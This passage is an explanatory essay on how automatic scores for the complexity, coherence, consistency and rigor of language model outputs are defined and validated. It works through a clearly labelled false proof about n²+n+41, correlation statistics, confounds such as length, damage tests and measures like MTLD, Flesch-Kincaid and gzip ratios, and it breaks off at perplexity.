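# Scoring the complexity, coherence and rigor of language model outputs

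## What is scored and what the scores are meant to show

A language model is a computer program that takes a written request, called a prompt, and returns text, called an output. The output may be an essay, a summary, a piece of code or a proof, sometimes with pages of reasoning before the final answer. Researchers and companies have devised many ways to turn an output into a number, which they present as a measure of how complex, coherent, consistent or rigorous the text is. Readers usually also care about other qualities, above all whether the text is right. The number then serves as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality they care about. Whatever the score is called, evidence is needed to show how good a proxy it is.

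### Tokens, probabilities, embeddings and judges

Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. For example, after "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.95 and "Lyon" 0.001 (these figures are invented). The program then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. The choice usually involves some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to different outputs.

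The same calculation works on a finished text, whoever wrote it. One runs the text through a model, looks up the probability the model gave each actual next token, and takes the negative logarithm. "Paris" contributes 0.05 and "Lyon" 6.9. The sum over the text is its surprisal, and perplexity expresses the same quantity as an average per token. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of how written artifacts accumulate among interacting language models, uses surprisal under GPT-2 medium, a small, old model, as one part of a composite score for complexity. Surprisal depends on the model that supplies the probabilities as well as on the text. It also does not directly measure truth, since a popular error in familiar words is easier to predict than a true but little-known result.

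An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a model computes for a word, a sentence or a whole text. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow in space and is close to 1 when two arrows point in nearly the same direction. In *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, a survey of automatic scores, Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) warn that sentences with opposite meanings can also get similar embeddings. "The bridge is safe" and "The bridge is not safe" share a topic and nearly all their words, so a similarity score may hardly separate them. This does no harm for some purposes. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of large models, uses embeddings only to filter pairs of claims in a search for contradictions. An answer with 40 claims contains 780 pairs, too many to examine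 one by one, so the procedure skips every pair with a cosine similarity below 0.65 and counts it as free of contradiction.

A judge model is a language model used to score an output or pick the better of two. The request may include a rubric, which is a written list of criteria with points, and sometimes a reference answer. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 papers on natural language generation (NLG) from 2020 to 2025. Judge models appeared in fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025, when human evaluation had fallen to 43%. Unlike a word count, a judge model's rating depends on what the model learned about the world in training, so a rating of "coherence" may partly reflect whether the claims match what it learned. Oliva and colleagues note that judges may still give high marks to polished answers with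 wrong facts, and that rewording the prompt can change the score even when the criterion stays the same.

### Five properties of a text

Complexity is how varied, elaborate or hard to predict a text is, according to a stated formula. A false sentence can score higher than a true one if it is longer and uses longer, rarer words. *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025), a catalogue of 111 criteria for judging language systems, places complexity among the "features", properties for which neither end of the scale is better in general. For example, a tool that simplifies text for learners ought to score low, while a story generator may do better to score high.

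Coherence is how well the sentences of a text connect and follow from one another. A coherent text can still be inaccurate, as in "Sydney is the capital of Australia. The federal parliament therefore sits there. Visitors who want to watch a debate should book a hotel near the harbour." Each sentence leads to the next, but the capital is Canberra, so the hotel advice is wrong too. The sentences in "Canberra is the capital of Australia. Copper conducts electricity. Seven is a prime number" are all true, but the text is incoherent because they are unrelated.

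Consistency is the absence of contradiction, either within one output or between several outputs of the same model. The title of *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025), a paper on whether language models notice incoherence in stories, gives an example of inconsistency. A contradiction always means that something is false, but a consistent output can be false too. If an answer dates the opening of the Eiffel Tower to 1889 in one paragraph and 1899 in another, a reader can tell that at least one date is wrong without looking it up. An answer that gives 1899 throughout is consistent but still wrong, since the tower opened in 1889. Several outputs can also agree and be wrong, because a model can repeat the same error on every run.

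Rigor is the degree to which the earlier parts of an argument justify each new step. Correctness means that an output's claims agree with the facts or, for an argument, that the argument is valid. Rigor is the closest of the other four properties to correctness, because if the premises are true and every step follows, the conclusion is also true. This closeness also makes real rigor about as hard to check as correctness, and a score for it may reflect only outward signs, such as numbered steps and frequent use of "therefore". A correct answer can also have no rigor at all, such as a "no" given without any argument when the answer is no.

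Belz and colleagues sort their criteria by what an evaluator has to look at. An evaluator can judge complexity, coherence or internal consistency from the output alone, but has to consult something outside the text to judge factual truth. Scores of the first kind are easier to produce because they don't require outside sources, which helps explain why they exist. For the same reason, a text can score high on them and still be false.

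Researchers use these names less consistently than these definitions suggest. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft and colleagues (2020) found more than 200 terms for aspects of text quality. According to Belz and colleagues, the survey team could reduce these to 71 distinct criteria. In one example, "fluency" meant that a text was grammatical, while in another it also meant that the text was logical.

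The meaning of "coherence" has shifted in the same way. In *Thomson* it means that the claims in an answer do not contradict one another, which is consistency in the sense given above. The judge prompt in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) covers grammatical readability, connected ideas and a steady train of thought, and it lets contradictions lower the rating even when individual claims are true. The five-point rubric in *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) covers organization, the progression of ideas, word choice and grammar. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) contains several wordings of the criterion, from sentences that connect logically to sentences that "fit together and sound natural". A smooth but false paragraph would score well on most of these criteria, while a paragraph with one buried contradiction would score well on some and badly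 on others.

The overlap between these qualities may come partly from readers themselves. In *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text*, Pham, Manakhimova and colleagues (2026) asked German speakers to rate machine-written summaries on pairs of opposite adjectives, disregarding the content as far as they could. The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together. "Coherent", "logical", "precise" and "complete" formed a single group, which accounted for 54% of the variation in the ratings. Simplicity formed its own group, both for summaries and in a parallel study of translations. So people seem to perceive complexity separately, but their impression of coherence is tied to their impressions of logic and precision, even when they are asked to disregard the content.

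In published work, it is often unclear which property a score measures. In a hand-checked sample of 50 papers, Yang and colleagues found that only 21–36% of the mentions of a metric included the criterion it measured. When a criterion's name, its definition and the question put to the evaluators disagree, Belz and colleagues go by the question, which is a sensible rule. The equivalent for an automatic score is to go by the formula or the judge's prompt.

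### Two answers to a question about primes

Suppose someone asks a language model whether n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 up. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that no whole number divides except 1 and itself. Su's *Formula for Primes?* credits the mathematician Euler with discovering that the formula gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39. The values begin 41, 43, 47, 53 and reach 1,601 at n = 39. Here are two possible outputs, both written for illustration.

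**Answer A**

> No. At n = 40 the value is 1,681 = 41 × 41, which is not prime.

**Answer B**

> Yes, the value is prime for every whole number n. Let f(n) = n² + n + 41. f(0) = 41, which is prime. Suppose that f(n − 1) is prime. Then f(n) = f(n − 1) + 2n. Because f(n − 1) is a prime larger than 2n, the two share no factor except 1, so their sum, f(n), shares no factor except 1 with either of them. A number built in this way has no factors other than 1 and itself, so f(n) is prime. By induction, every value is prime.

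Answer A is correct and complete, because one counterexample refutes a claim about every number. Answer B is wrong, although its method, induction, is sound. Induction proves a claim for the first number, then proves that whenever the claim holds for one number it also holds for the next. Most of the steps in Answer B are also sound. Each value exceeds the one before it by 2n, a prime larger than 2n shares no factor with 2n except 1, and the sum of two numbers without a common factor shares none with either of them.

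The proof fails in its eighth sentence. A number that shares no factor with two other numbers can still be composite, that is, not prime. For example, 7 and 2 have no common factor, but their sum is 9 = 3 × 3. The same thing happens at n = 40, where the previous value, 1,601, and 2n, which is 80, have no common factor but add up to 1,681 = 41 × 41. *Euler's prime-producing polynomial revisited* notes that infinitely many values of the formula are composite. For instance, 41 divides every term of the formula whenever n is a positive multiple of 41.

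A reader in a hurry might well prefer B. It is longer and more technical than A, states its method, proceeds in order, links its sentences with "because" and "therefore", and never contradicts itself. Its only flaw is a lack of rigor in one sentence, which looks much like the sentences around it. Spot checks would not quickly expose the flaw, because the sentence's claim holds for the first forty values, from n = 0 to n = 39. Lehman, Leighton and Meyer use the same formula in *Propositions* to teach that no finite number of checks can establish a claim about infinitely many numbers.

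### Why people want such scores, and three uses for them

The primes example can be checked with a minute of arithmetic, but much of what language models write is harder to check. Lehman and colleagues recall that a published false proof of the four-colour theorem (four colours are enough for any map) stood for ten years in the late 19th century before anyone found the mistake, and that Andrew Wiles's original proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was wrong and took him and several collaborators another year to fix. Both mistakes persisted even though experts wanted to read the proofs. A research report with two hundred claims may take an expert days to check, a forecast can't be checked until its date arrives, and correctness mostly doesn't matter for a short story. A program can score a million outputs overnight. Human evaluation is the accepted standard, but as Oliva and colleagues observe, it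 is expensive and does not scale.

How reliable such a score must be depends on how it is used. The least demanding use is monitoring one model by comparing its outputs with its earlier ones, or with those of an unaltered copy, to notice when something has gone wrong. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* reports coherence ratings of this kind for 960 saved answers in an experiment that alters a model's internal workings. A crude score can be enough for this. If a change to the model turns its prose into repetitive fragments, even a rough coherence score should fall, and a person can then read the outputs to find out why, losing an hour if it was a false alarm.

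Ranking different models is harder, because the score has to mean the same thing for models that write differently. Oliva and colleagues warn that judge models may favour length over substance. They also cite work by Novikova and colleagues from 2017 in which automatic metrics identified poor systems fairly well but struggled to tell middling outputs from good ones, the distinction that matters most to a buyer choosing between two strong models. Many rankings use a single combined score, which also depends on how its parts are weighted. The overall score in *Thomson* gives about 40% to completeness, 35% to factuality, 20% to relevance and 5% to coherence, so a model that constantly contradicted itself would lose only about five points out of 100 for incoherence. Different weights could reverse the order of two models. Anyone who ranks models this way needs to test statistically, on outputs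 from several models, whether the score tracks the quality in question.

Using a score as a reward in training places the heaviest demand on it, because training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the score favours Answer B over Answer A, the model learns to write more answers like B, whether or not anyone intended to reward polish. The outputs also change during training, so a score that tracked quality on the old outputs may stop tracking it on the new ones.

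## How to test whether a score tracks quality

Testing a score takes five steps. The tester names the quality that matters, obtains a measure of it that does not depend on the score, compares the two over many outputs, controls for other properties such as length, and then deliberately damages some texts to see whether the score falls. Most automatic scores come with evidence from the third step only. According to Oliva and colleagues, researchers who introduced a score usually showed that it correlated with human ratings on one task.

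### Naming the quality and measuring it

A correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no relation) to 1. In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) measured correlations between human ratings of the same texts on different criteria, for six tasks including translation, summarization and dialogue. For most pairs of criteria, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5, or lower. For most tasks, none of the 25 automatic scores they examined tracked all the criteria well. Evidence that a score tracks fluency is therefore weak evidence that it tracks accuracy, and a test against "overall quality" doesn't show whether it tracks either one.

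The best way to measure correctness is to use questions with verified answers, such as solved mathematics problems or programming tasks with automatic tests. These questions do not measure rigor, because an output can reach the right answer through wrong steps. A score that works on school mathematics may also fail on a research report.

For coherence or clarity the measure has to come from human readers, and the tester first needs to know whether those readers agree with one another. The plain percentage of agreement is misleading because raters sometimes agree by luck. Suppose two raters each mark 90% of outputs as coherent. If they did so at random, they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the outputs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

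κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two raters agree on 85% of outputs, kappa is 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, shows how low these figures can be. Its three human annotators ranked the three set-ups in the same order, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09 to 0.14. Three judge models agreed with each other much more, at 0.41, but even the one that followed the human ranking most closely correlated with it at only 0.33. Judge models may agree because they share tendencies, so a second judge model is a poor substitute for an independent measure. Using a model to judge its own work is worse.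 Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) warn in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* that a language model used both to rank search results and to judge them may simply confirm its own decisions.

A score can agree closely with human ratings and still favor incorrect answers. If a hurried reader preferred Answer B, the false proof about primes, a score that perfectly reproduced that preference would rank it above the correct Answer A. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judge models compare 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Two cheap judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, matched the votes more closely than the larger Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 did. The researchers point out that this shows the cheap judges' preferences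 are closer to the voters', not that their verdicts are more correct. Where the three cheapest judges all gave a clear verdict, all three went against the voter in 15.8% of cases, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. The judges may share a bias, or the voter may have picked the worse answer, and it is impossible to tell which from the votes alone.

### Comparing the score with the measure

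When each output is either right or wrong, the usual statistic is AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly picked correct output has a higher score than a randomly picked wrong one, with a tie counted as half. Suppose three correct outputs score 9, 7 and 4, and two wrong ones score 8 and 3. The correct output has the higher score in four of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong output, so the AUROC is about 0.67. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

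AUROC does not depend on the share of outputs that are correct, so it can't show how far to trust a high score. Suppose 80% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones score above some cutoff. If half of all outputs are correct, 80% of those above the cutoff are correct. If only 5% of outputs are correct, as may happen with very hard questions, that 80% drops to 17%, while the AUROC stays the same.

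For graded measures, such as an expert's marks, testers often use rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the outputs. To calculate Kendall's tau, they count the pairs of outputs that the score and the expert rank in the same order, subtract the number ranked in opposite orders, and divide by the total number of pairs (a common variant adjusts the total for ties). Five essays make ten pairs. If the score reverses the expert's top two essays and also the bottom two, but otherwise matches the expert's order, tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Spearman's rho, which is based on the differences between ranks, is 0.8 for the same essays, so a tau from one paper isn't directly comparable with a rho from another. Pearson's r uses the values themselves and measures how closely a plot of scores against marks follows a straight line.

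A score can do well on all of these statistics without matching the expert's marks. A judge model that always gives one point less than the expert has a correlation of 1 with the expert but never gives the same mark. This matters to anyone who uses a fixed cutoff, such as "publish everything rated 4 or above". In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judge models reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human ratings, but only 27 also passed a test of whether their agreement, measured by kappa, was similar to that of human raters.

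### Single outputs and whole models

Suppose that N models each answer the same M questions, and that every answer has an automatic score and a measured quality. There are two common ways to correlate them, which Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, set out as follows:

- System level: average the scores and the qualities of each model over all M questions, then correlate the N pairs of averages.
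- Item level: for each question, correlate the scores and the qualities of the N answers, then average the M correlations.

A score can track human ratings much better when comparing whole systems than when comparing single outputs. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) cites results for BLEU, an old translation score that counts word sequences shared with a human translation. For translation into English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was above 0.9 for whole systems and below 0.5 for single segments, which are roughly sentences.

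A score can be good enough to rank two models but nearly useless for choosing between two answers, mainly because averaging cancels random error. Suppose every output of model A deserves 60 points, every output of model B deserves 50, and the score adds a bell-shaped random error with a standard deviation of 20 points. A single output of A outscores a single output of B only 64% of the time, but the average of 100 outputs of A beats the average of 100 outputs of B more than 99.9% of the time.

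Averaging many verdicts cancels random errors but not errors that lean one way. In the study by Han and Kim, agreement with single votes was low for every judge, with a median kappa of 0.22, but the tau between the judge's ranking of nine models and the voters' ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Haiku and Flash-Lite, with kappas of 0.27 and 0.30, both reached a tau of 0.89, which is consistent with random errors that average out. GPT-6 Luna had a tau of 0.17. On 16 of the 23 pairs of models that Han and Kim examined, even the largest samples of its verdicts, up to 100 per pair, did not reliably favor the model that the voters preferred.

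A score can even have a high system-level correlation with accuracy when the relation within each model is the opposite. Suppose a small model is right 40% of the time and a large one 80%. The small model's correct answers average 200 words and its wrong ones 300. The large model's correct answers average 400 words and its wrong ones 500. Overall, the small model averages 260 words and the large one 420, so the model that writes more is also more accurate. But choosing the longest of several answers from either model would tend to select wrong ones. Larger models may differ from smaller ones in many ways, and if they are also more accurate, every property that grows with size will correlate with accuracy across models.

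System-level correlations also rest on few points. A correlation over five models has five points, no matter how many thousands of outputs went into the averages. A score that put five models in random order would reach a tau of 0.8 or more in 5 of the 120 possible orders, or about 4% of the time, so a researcher who tries 25 worthless scores can expect one of them to look this good. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. For Pearson's r the standard formula is

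tanh(arctanh(r) ± 1.96/√(n − 3))

where n is the number of models. An r of 0.9 over five models gives an interval from 0.09 to 0.99, and over eight models from 0.53 to 0.98. The formula assumes a bell-shaped distribution, which Deutsch and colleagues did not generally find in data on summaries. They recommend bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the same models and inputs, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the correlation each time. Their intervals were wide too.

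In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) tested ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of adjacent words that a summary shares with a human-written one. With 16 summarization systems, the interval for its correlation with human judgments ran from −0.09 to 0.84. They also found that collections of test systems mix very good systems with very bad ones, which makes the systems easy to rank. Papers that announced a better summarizer reported an average gain of 0.5 points on ROUGE-1, the version for single words. Among pairs of systems less than 0.5 points apart, the ROUGE-1 ranking had almost no correlation with the human ranking.

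Item-level tests have many more data points than system-level tests, so even a weak correlation can be statistically significant. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) found only one significant correlation between an automatic score and a human rating at system level, at 0.73. At sentence level, all the correlations were significant but low. A tester should therefore measure the correlation at the level where the score will be used, and report its size with a confidence interval.

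### Removing confounds

A confound is a property that goes along with both the score and the quality and so can make the two look related. Suppose that over 200 outputs a coherence score correlates 0.50 with quality, which looks respectable. The score also correlates 0.80 with length, and length correlates 0.60 with quality (all three figures are invented). The partial correlation estimates the relation between score and quality that remains when length is held constant:

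partial r = (r(score, quality) − r(score, length) × r(length, quality)) / √((1 − r(score, length)²) × (1 − r(length, quality)²))

If length were the only link between score and quality, their expected correlation would be 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. The observed correlation is 0.50, a difference of 0.02. Dividing this by √(0.36 × 0.64), which also equals 0.48, gives a partial correlation of about 0.04. With 200 outputs, the 95% interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.18, so the data are compatible with no relation between score and quality after controlling for length. Word count alone predicts quality better than the score does, with a correlation of 0.60 compared with 0.50.

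If outputs are longer because they contain more of what they should, holding length constant also removes part of their quality. A proof that covers every case is longer than one that skips a case, and a summary of a drug trial that reports the side effects is longer than one that omits them. The formula can't show whether the extra words are content or padding, because the three correlations could be exactly the same either way.

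An experiment can separate the effect of length from the effect of content. The tester pads some outputs with sentences that add nothing and shortens others without dropping a claim. If padding raises the score, the score depends on length itself. If only added content raises it, the plain correlation of 0.50 was closer to the truth than the partial correlation. A tester who can't run the experiment should report both correlations.

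Question difficulty is another likely confound, since easy questions tend to get answers that are both fluent and right. The item-level correlation described above controls for difficulty by comparing only answers to the same question. Partial correlation removes only the linear effects of measured confounds.

### Damaging a text on purpose

In the last step, the tester edits a good text to make two new versions, one with a known flaw and one with the same content in different words. If the score tracks the quality in question, the flaw should change it more than the rewording does. For example, Answer A reads "No. At n = 40 the value is 1,681 = 41 × 41, which is not prime." A harmful edit changes the last factor to 43, which makes the equation false. A harmless edit could be "No. When n is 40, the formula gives 1,681, the square of 41, so it is composite." The harmful edit changes one digit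 and the harmless one changes most of the words, so a score that reacts mainly to wording will fail the test.

The test needs the harmless version because almost any edit changes a score. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to MAUVE, which measures how far a collection of machine-written texts differs from a collection of human ones. The GPT-2 version of MAUVE moved by 27.6 units when a language model inserted contradictions and by 27.3 when the model only paraphrased, where one unit is the ordinary variation between samples of human text. Without the paraphrases, a tester would have concluded that MAUVE detects contradictions. The researchers therefore required their own coherence score, CHORD, to respond clearly more to harmful edits than to the heaviest paraphrasing.

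A useful set of damaged texts varies the kind, place and severity of the flaw. Sai and colleagues wrote 34 templates that each target one criterion. One changes "Cameron is the director of Titanic" to "Kate is the director of Titanic", which makes the sentence false but keeps it grammatical. They also asked people to rate the damaged texts, which shows how far the score should drop. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) replaced ten tokens with random ones in paragraphs of about 256 tokens. This lowered the GPT-2 version of MAUVE by 99.4% when the replaced tokens were at the end of the paragraph, but by only 1.3% when they were at the start. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) uses six levels of severity, from no damage to the worst, and a good score should fall from each level to the next.

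Testing a score on extreme cases can quickly reveal its flaws. He et al. strung together common four-token phrases from Wikipedia at random, which produces nonsense. GPT-2 gave this nonsense a perplexity of about 4.5 and real paragraphs about 25.6, so treating lower perplexity as better would have ranked the nonsense above the real text.

Failing a damage test is strong evidence against a score, but passing one is weaker evidence in its favour, because artificial flaws are often cruder than the ones language models produce on their own. A score may detect a swapped name and still miss the false sentence in Answer B. The damage also needs checking, since a language model asked to insert a contradiction may fail to do so, or may write so clumsily that the score changes because of the style.

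### What a 2025 review found

Oliva and colleagues reviewed how researchers had validated automatic scores, from word-overlap counts to judge models, and concluded that the published correlations with human judgment are usually not robust enough to justify general use. Findings on ROUGE conflict. A 2013 study of news summaries found that ROUGE-1 was the weakest version and ROUGE-4, which counts four-word sequences, the strongest. A 2016 study of scientific articles favoured ROUGE-3, and a 2017 study found ROUGE-1 best on a different dataset. Researchers also disagree about which quality automatic scores track. A 2005 paper found them better at judging whether a text conveys the right content than whether it is fluent, while a 2009 paper found that most of them tracked fluency more closely than accuracy.

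Some of the review's examples concern the people and texts used to test a score. In a 2022 study, people preferred summaries by the language model GPT-3 to those of older systems, but scores based on human-written references ranked the older systems higher. In a comparison across 20 datasets, judge models agreed better with non-experts than with experts. The first validation of RAGAS, a set of scores for systems that answer from retrieved documents, relied on two human annotators.

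The review collects other people's results without reanalysing their data, and much of its evidence concerns scores that need a human-written reference. Its case against general use is still strong, because a score that worked everywhere would not produce such contradictory findings. The review does not rule out scores that someone has tested on the task at hand, and it recommends choosing scores by task. In medicine, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) gathered 13 studies that correlated judge models' scores with expert ratings and found correlations from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. A hospital that adopted a judge model because of the 0.94 result would still need to run the same comparison on its own documents to learn how well the model's scores match expert ratings there.

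## Complexity scores from word counts, compression and perplexity

Complexity scores are the easiest text scores to compute, because most of them need only the text and a formula. A reader can calculate several by hand for the two answers about primes, the correct one-line Answer A and the false proof in Answer B. Counting only English words, and not numbers, symbols or formulas, Answer A has 9 words and Answer B has 63.

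### Variety of words

The type-token ratio (TTR) is the simplest measure of a varied vocabulary:

TTR = number of different words / total number of words

Answer A repeats only "is", so 8 of its 9 words are different, a ratio of 0.89. Answer B uses "is" and "prime" six times each. It has 42 different words out of 63, counting "factor" and "factors" separately, so its ratio is 0.67. The one-line Answer A therefore scores higher for vocabulary richness.

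The result is due to length. Common words repeat as a text gets longer, so the ratio of distinct words to total words tends to fall. The first nine words of Answer B ("Yes, the value is prime for every whole number") are all different, so a nine-word comparison gives B a ratio of 1 and puts it ahead of A. Comparing raw ratios between texts of different lengths mostly shows which text is shorter.

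The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD) is a common correction. McCarthy and Jarvis (2010), in *MTLD, vocd-D, and HD-D*, tested it against rival measures of vocabulary. A program reads the text word by word and keeps a running TTR. When the ratio drops to 0.72, the program counts one completed stretch, resets the ratio and carries on from the next word. It then does the same from the end of the text to the beginning. *PSI-Bench* (2026), a study of chatbots that simulate patients with depression, gives the formula as

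MTLD = ½ × (N / forward stretches + N / backward stretches)

where N is the number of words. A 300-word text with four stretches forward and five backward scores (75 + 60)/2 = 67.5, so on average it runs for about 67 words before its vocabulary becomes that repetitive.

MTLD is unstable for short texts, and *PSI-Bench* leaves out conversations where the simulated patient produces fewer than 100 words. In Answer A, the ratio of different words to total words never drops to 0.72, so there is no completed stretch and the formula divides by zero. In Answer B, the ratio is exactly 0.72 at the 25th word (18 different words out of 25) and then rises again. *PSI-Bench* ends a stretch when the ratio reaches 0.72, so the first one is 25 words long. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) ends a stretch only when the ratio falls below 0.72, which does not happen in Answer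 B until the 56th word. This difference in wording more than doubles the length of the first stretch here, though it would hardly matter in a long essay.

Another correction divides the number of different words by the number expected if the same number of words were drawn at random from a fixed vocabulary. For a vocabulary of V words and a text of C words, the expected number is V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C). Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) used this version on short stories in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* and described it as independent of length. But the correction makes little difference at that length. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a random 500-word text should contain about 496 different words, so the corrected score differs from the plain TTR by less than 1%. Averaging the TTR over every run of 50 consecutive words, as some linguists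 do, works better because every ratio then comes from the same number of words.

Unigram entropy measures how evenly a text spreads its words:

H = −Σ p(w) × log₂ p(w)

Here p(w) is the fraction of the text's words that are w, and the sum runs over all the different words. Answer A has an entropy of 2.95 bits and Answer B has 5.12, so B scores higher, the reverse of the TTR ranking. Length is again responsible, because a longer text can reach a higher entropy. A text of nine words can't exceed log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits even if it never repeats a word, while a text of 63 words can reach 5.98. Dividing each entropy by its maximum gives 0.93 for A and 0.86 for B, so A scores higher again.

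Neither TTR nor entropy depends on word order, so Answer B would get the same scores if someone shuffled its words into gibberish.

### Length of words and sentences

The Flesch-Kincaid grade level estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs in order to follow a text. The reference page *Flesch Score (Flesch Reading Ease and Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level)* gives it as

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

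Answer A has 9 words and 10 syllables in two sentences, which gives a grade of −0.7. Answer B has 63 words and 82 syllables in eight sentences, which gives 2.8. That grade corresponds to the second or third year of school, although Answer B is an induction proof about prime numbers. It is low because "prime", "factor" and "sum" are short words and the formula doesn't measure their meaning. Counting every number and symbol as a one-syllable word changes the grades to 0.2 and 3.2.

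There is evidence for the formula, but only for a narrow purpose. In *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975) tested 531 enlisted members of the US Navy on 18 passages from training manuals. They blanked out every fifth word and asked the readers to fill the gaps. A passage counted as ninth-grade material, for example, if half the readers with ninth-grade reading ability filled at least 35% of the gaps correctly. The researchers then used regression, a statistical method for fitting a formula to data, to predict these grades from the passages' words and sentences. They described the resulting formulas as specifically for Navy personnel reading Navy material. The passages ranged from grade 5.5 to 16.3, so both answers about primes fall outside the range of the data.

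Kincaid and colleagues also cite a correlation of about 0.70 between older readability formulas and schoolchildren's results on comprehension tests, so the formulas accounted for about half of the variation in those results. This is fairly good evidence that such scores track reading difficulty in text written by people. The scores don't measure accuracy, so a manual with the wrong torque setting for a bolt would get the same grade as the correct one.

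Dependency distance looks at how far apart related words stand in a sentence. A parser, a program that analyses grammar, links every word except the main one to the word it depends on. The score is the average length of these links:

mean dependency distance = sum of |position of word − position of the word it depends on| / number of links

The idea is that a reader has to keep a word in mind until the word it links to arrives. The last sentence of Answer B is "By induction, every value is prime". With "prime" as the main word, "by" links to "induction" (distance 1), "induction" to "prime" (4), "every" to "value" (1), "value" to "prime" (2) and "is" to "prime" (1), so the average is 9/5 = 1.8. Some grammars treat "is" as the main word and make "induction" depend on "by", which gives an average of 1.6. With "prime" as the main word and each formula counted as one word, a hand analysis of the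 full answers gives about 2.1 for A and 2.2 for B. The choice of grammar can change the score by more than that difference, so the score does not separate the two answers.

### Compression and Kolmogorov complexity

Compression programs shrink files by exploiting repetition, so the degree to which a text shrinks is a measure of how repetitive it is. The program gzip replaces a string of characters that has already occurred in roughly the last 32,000 with a short pointer to the earlier copy. It then assigns short codes to frequent symbols and longer codes to rare ones. The gzip ratio is

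gzip ratio = compressed size in bytes / original size in bytes

A lower ratio of compressed size to original size means more repetition, and researchers usually take a higher one to mean more complexity. Some, such as Tutone and colleagues, instead divide the original size by the compressed size, so a higher value in their study means a more repetitive text. Tutone and colleagues also compress the sequence of grammatical labels (noun, verb and so on) instead of the words, which measures repetition in sentence structure.

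Short texts get misleadingly high ratios because they have little room for repetition and because gzip adds at least 18 bytes of overhead to any text. Answer A is 64 bytes long, so this overhead alone adds 0.28 to its ratio.

The theoretical basis for compression scores is Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest computer program that prints x and then stops. The word "prime" repeated a million times has a very low K because a one-line program can print it. The first million digits of π also have a low K because a short program can calculate them. But gzip compresses those digits no better than random ones. It saves space only because ten possible digits can be stored in fewer bits than ordinary characters need.

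No program can compute K for every text. If one could, a programmer could put it inside a second program that goes through all possible texts in order of length, computes K for each one, and prints the first text whose K exceeds a million bits. If the second program were 100,000 bits long, it would print a text that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. If it were longer than a million bits, the programmer could raise the threshold to a trillion, which would add only a few bits to the program.

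Compression does give an upper bound. A compressed file together with the program that unpacks it is itself a program that prints the text, so

K(x) ≤ C(x) + c

where C(x) is the compressed size and c is the length of the unpacking program, which is the same for every text. The bound can be very loose, as with the digits of π, and nobody can rule out in general that a much shorter program exists. A gzip ratio is therefore a measure of the repetition that gzip can find, and the name "Kolmogorov complexity" for such a figure claims too much.

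Random noise scores highest on both measures. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits. So fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself, and nearly all strings are about as complex as a string of that length can be. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, found the same pattern with words. They made 1,000 documents of 479 words each, drawing every word in the vocabulary with equal probability, and another 1,000 in which common words came up more often. Both sets had higher gzip ratios than text by people or language models, and the equal-probability documents had the highest.

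Good writing compresses less than endless repetition but more than noise, so a higher ratio of compressed to original size doesn't always mean a better text. A sudden drop in the ratio is a simple way to detect an output that has got stuck repeating the same sentence, because such text compresses to a small fraction of its size.

### Perplexity

Perplexity also measures predictability, but it uses what a language model has learned from other texts. For N tokens,

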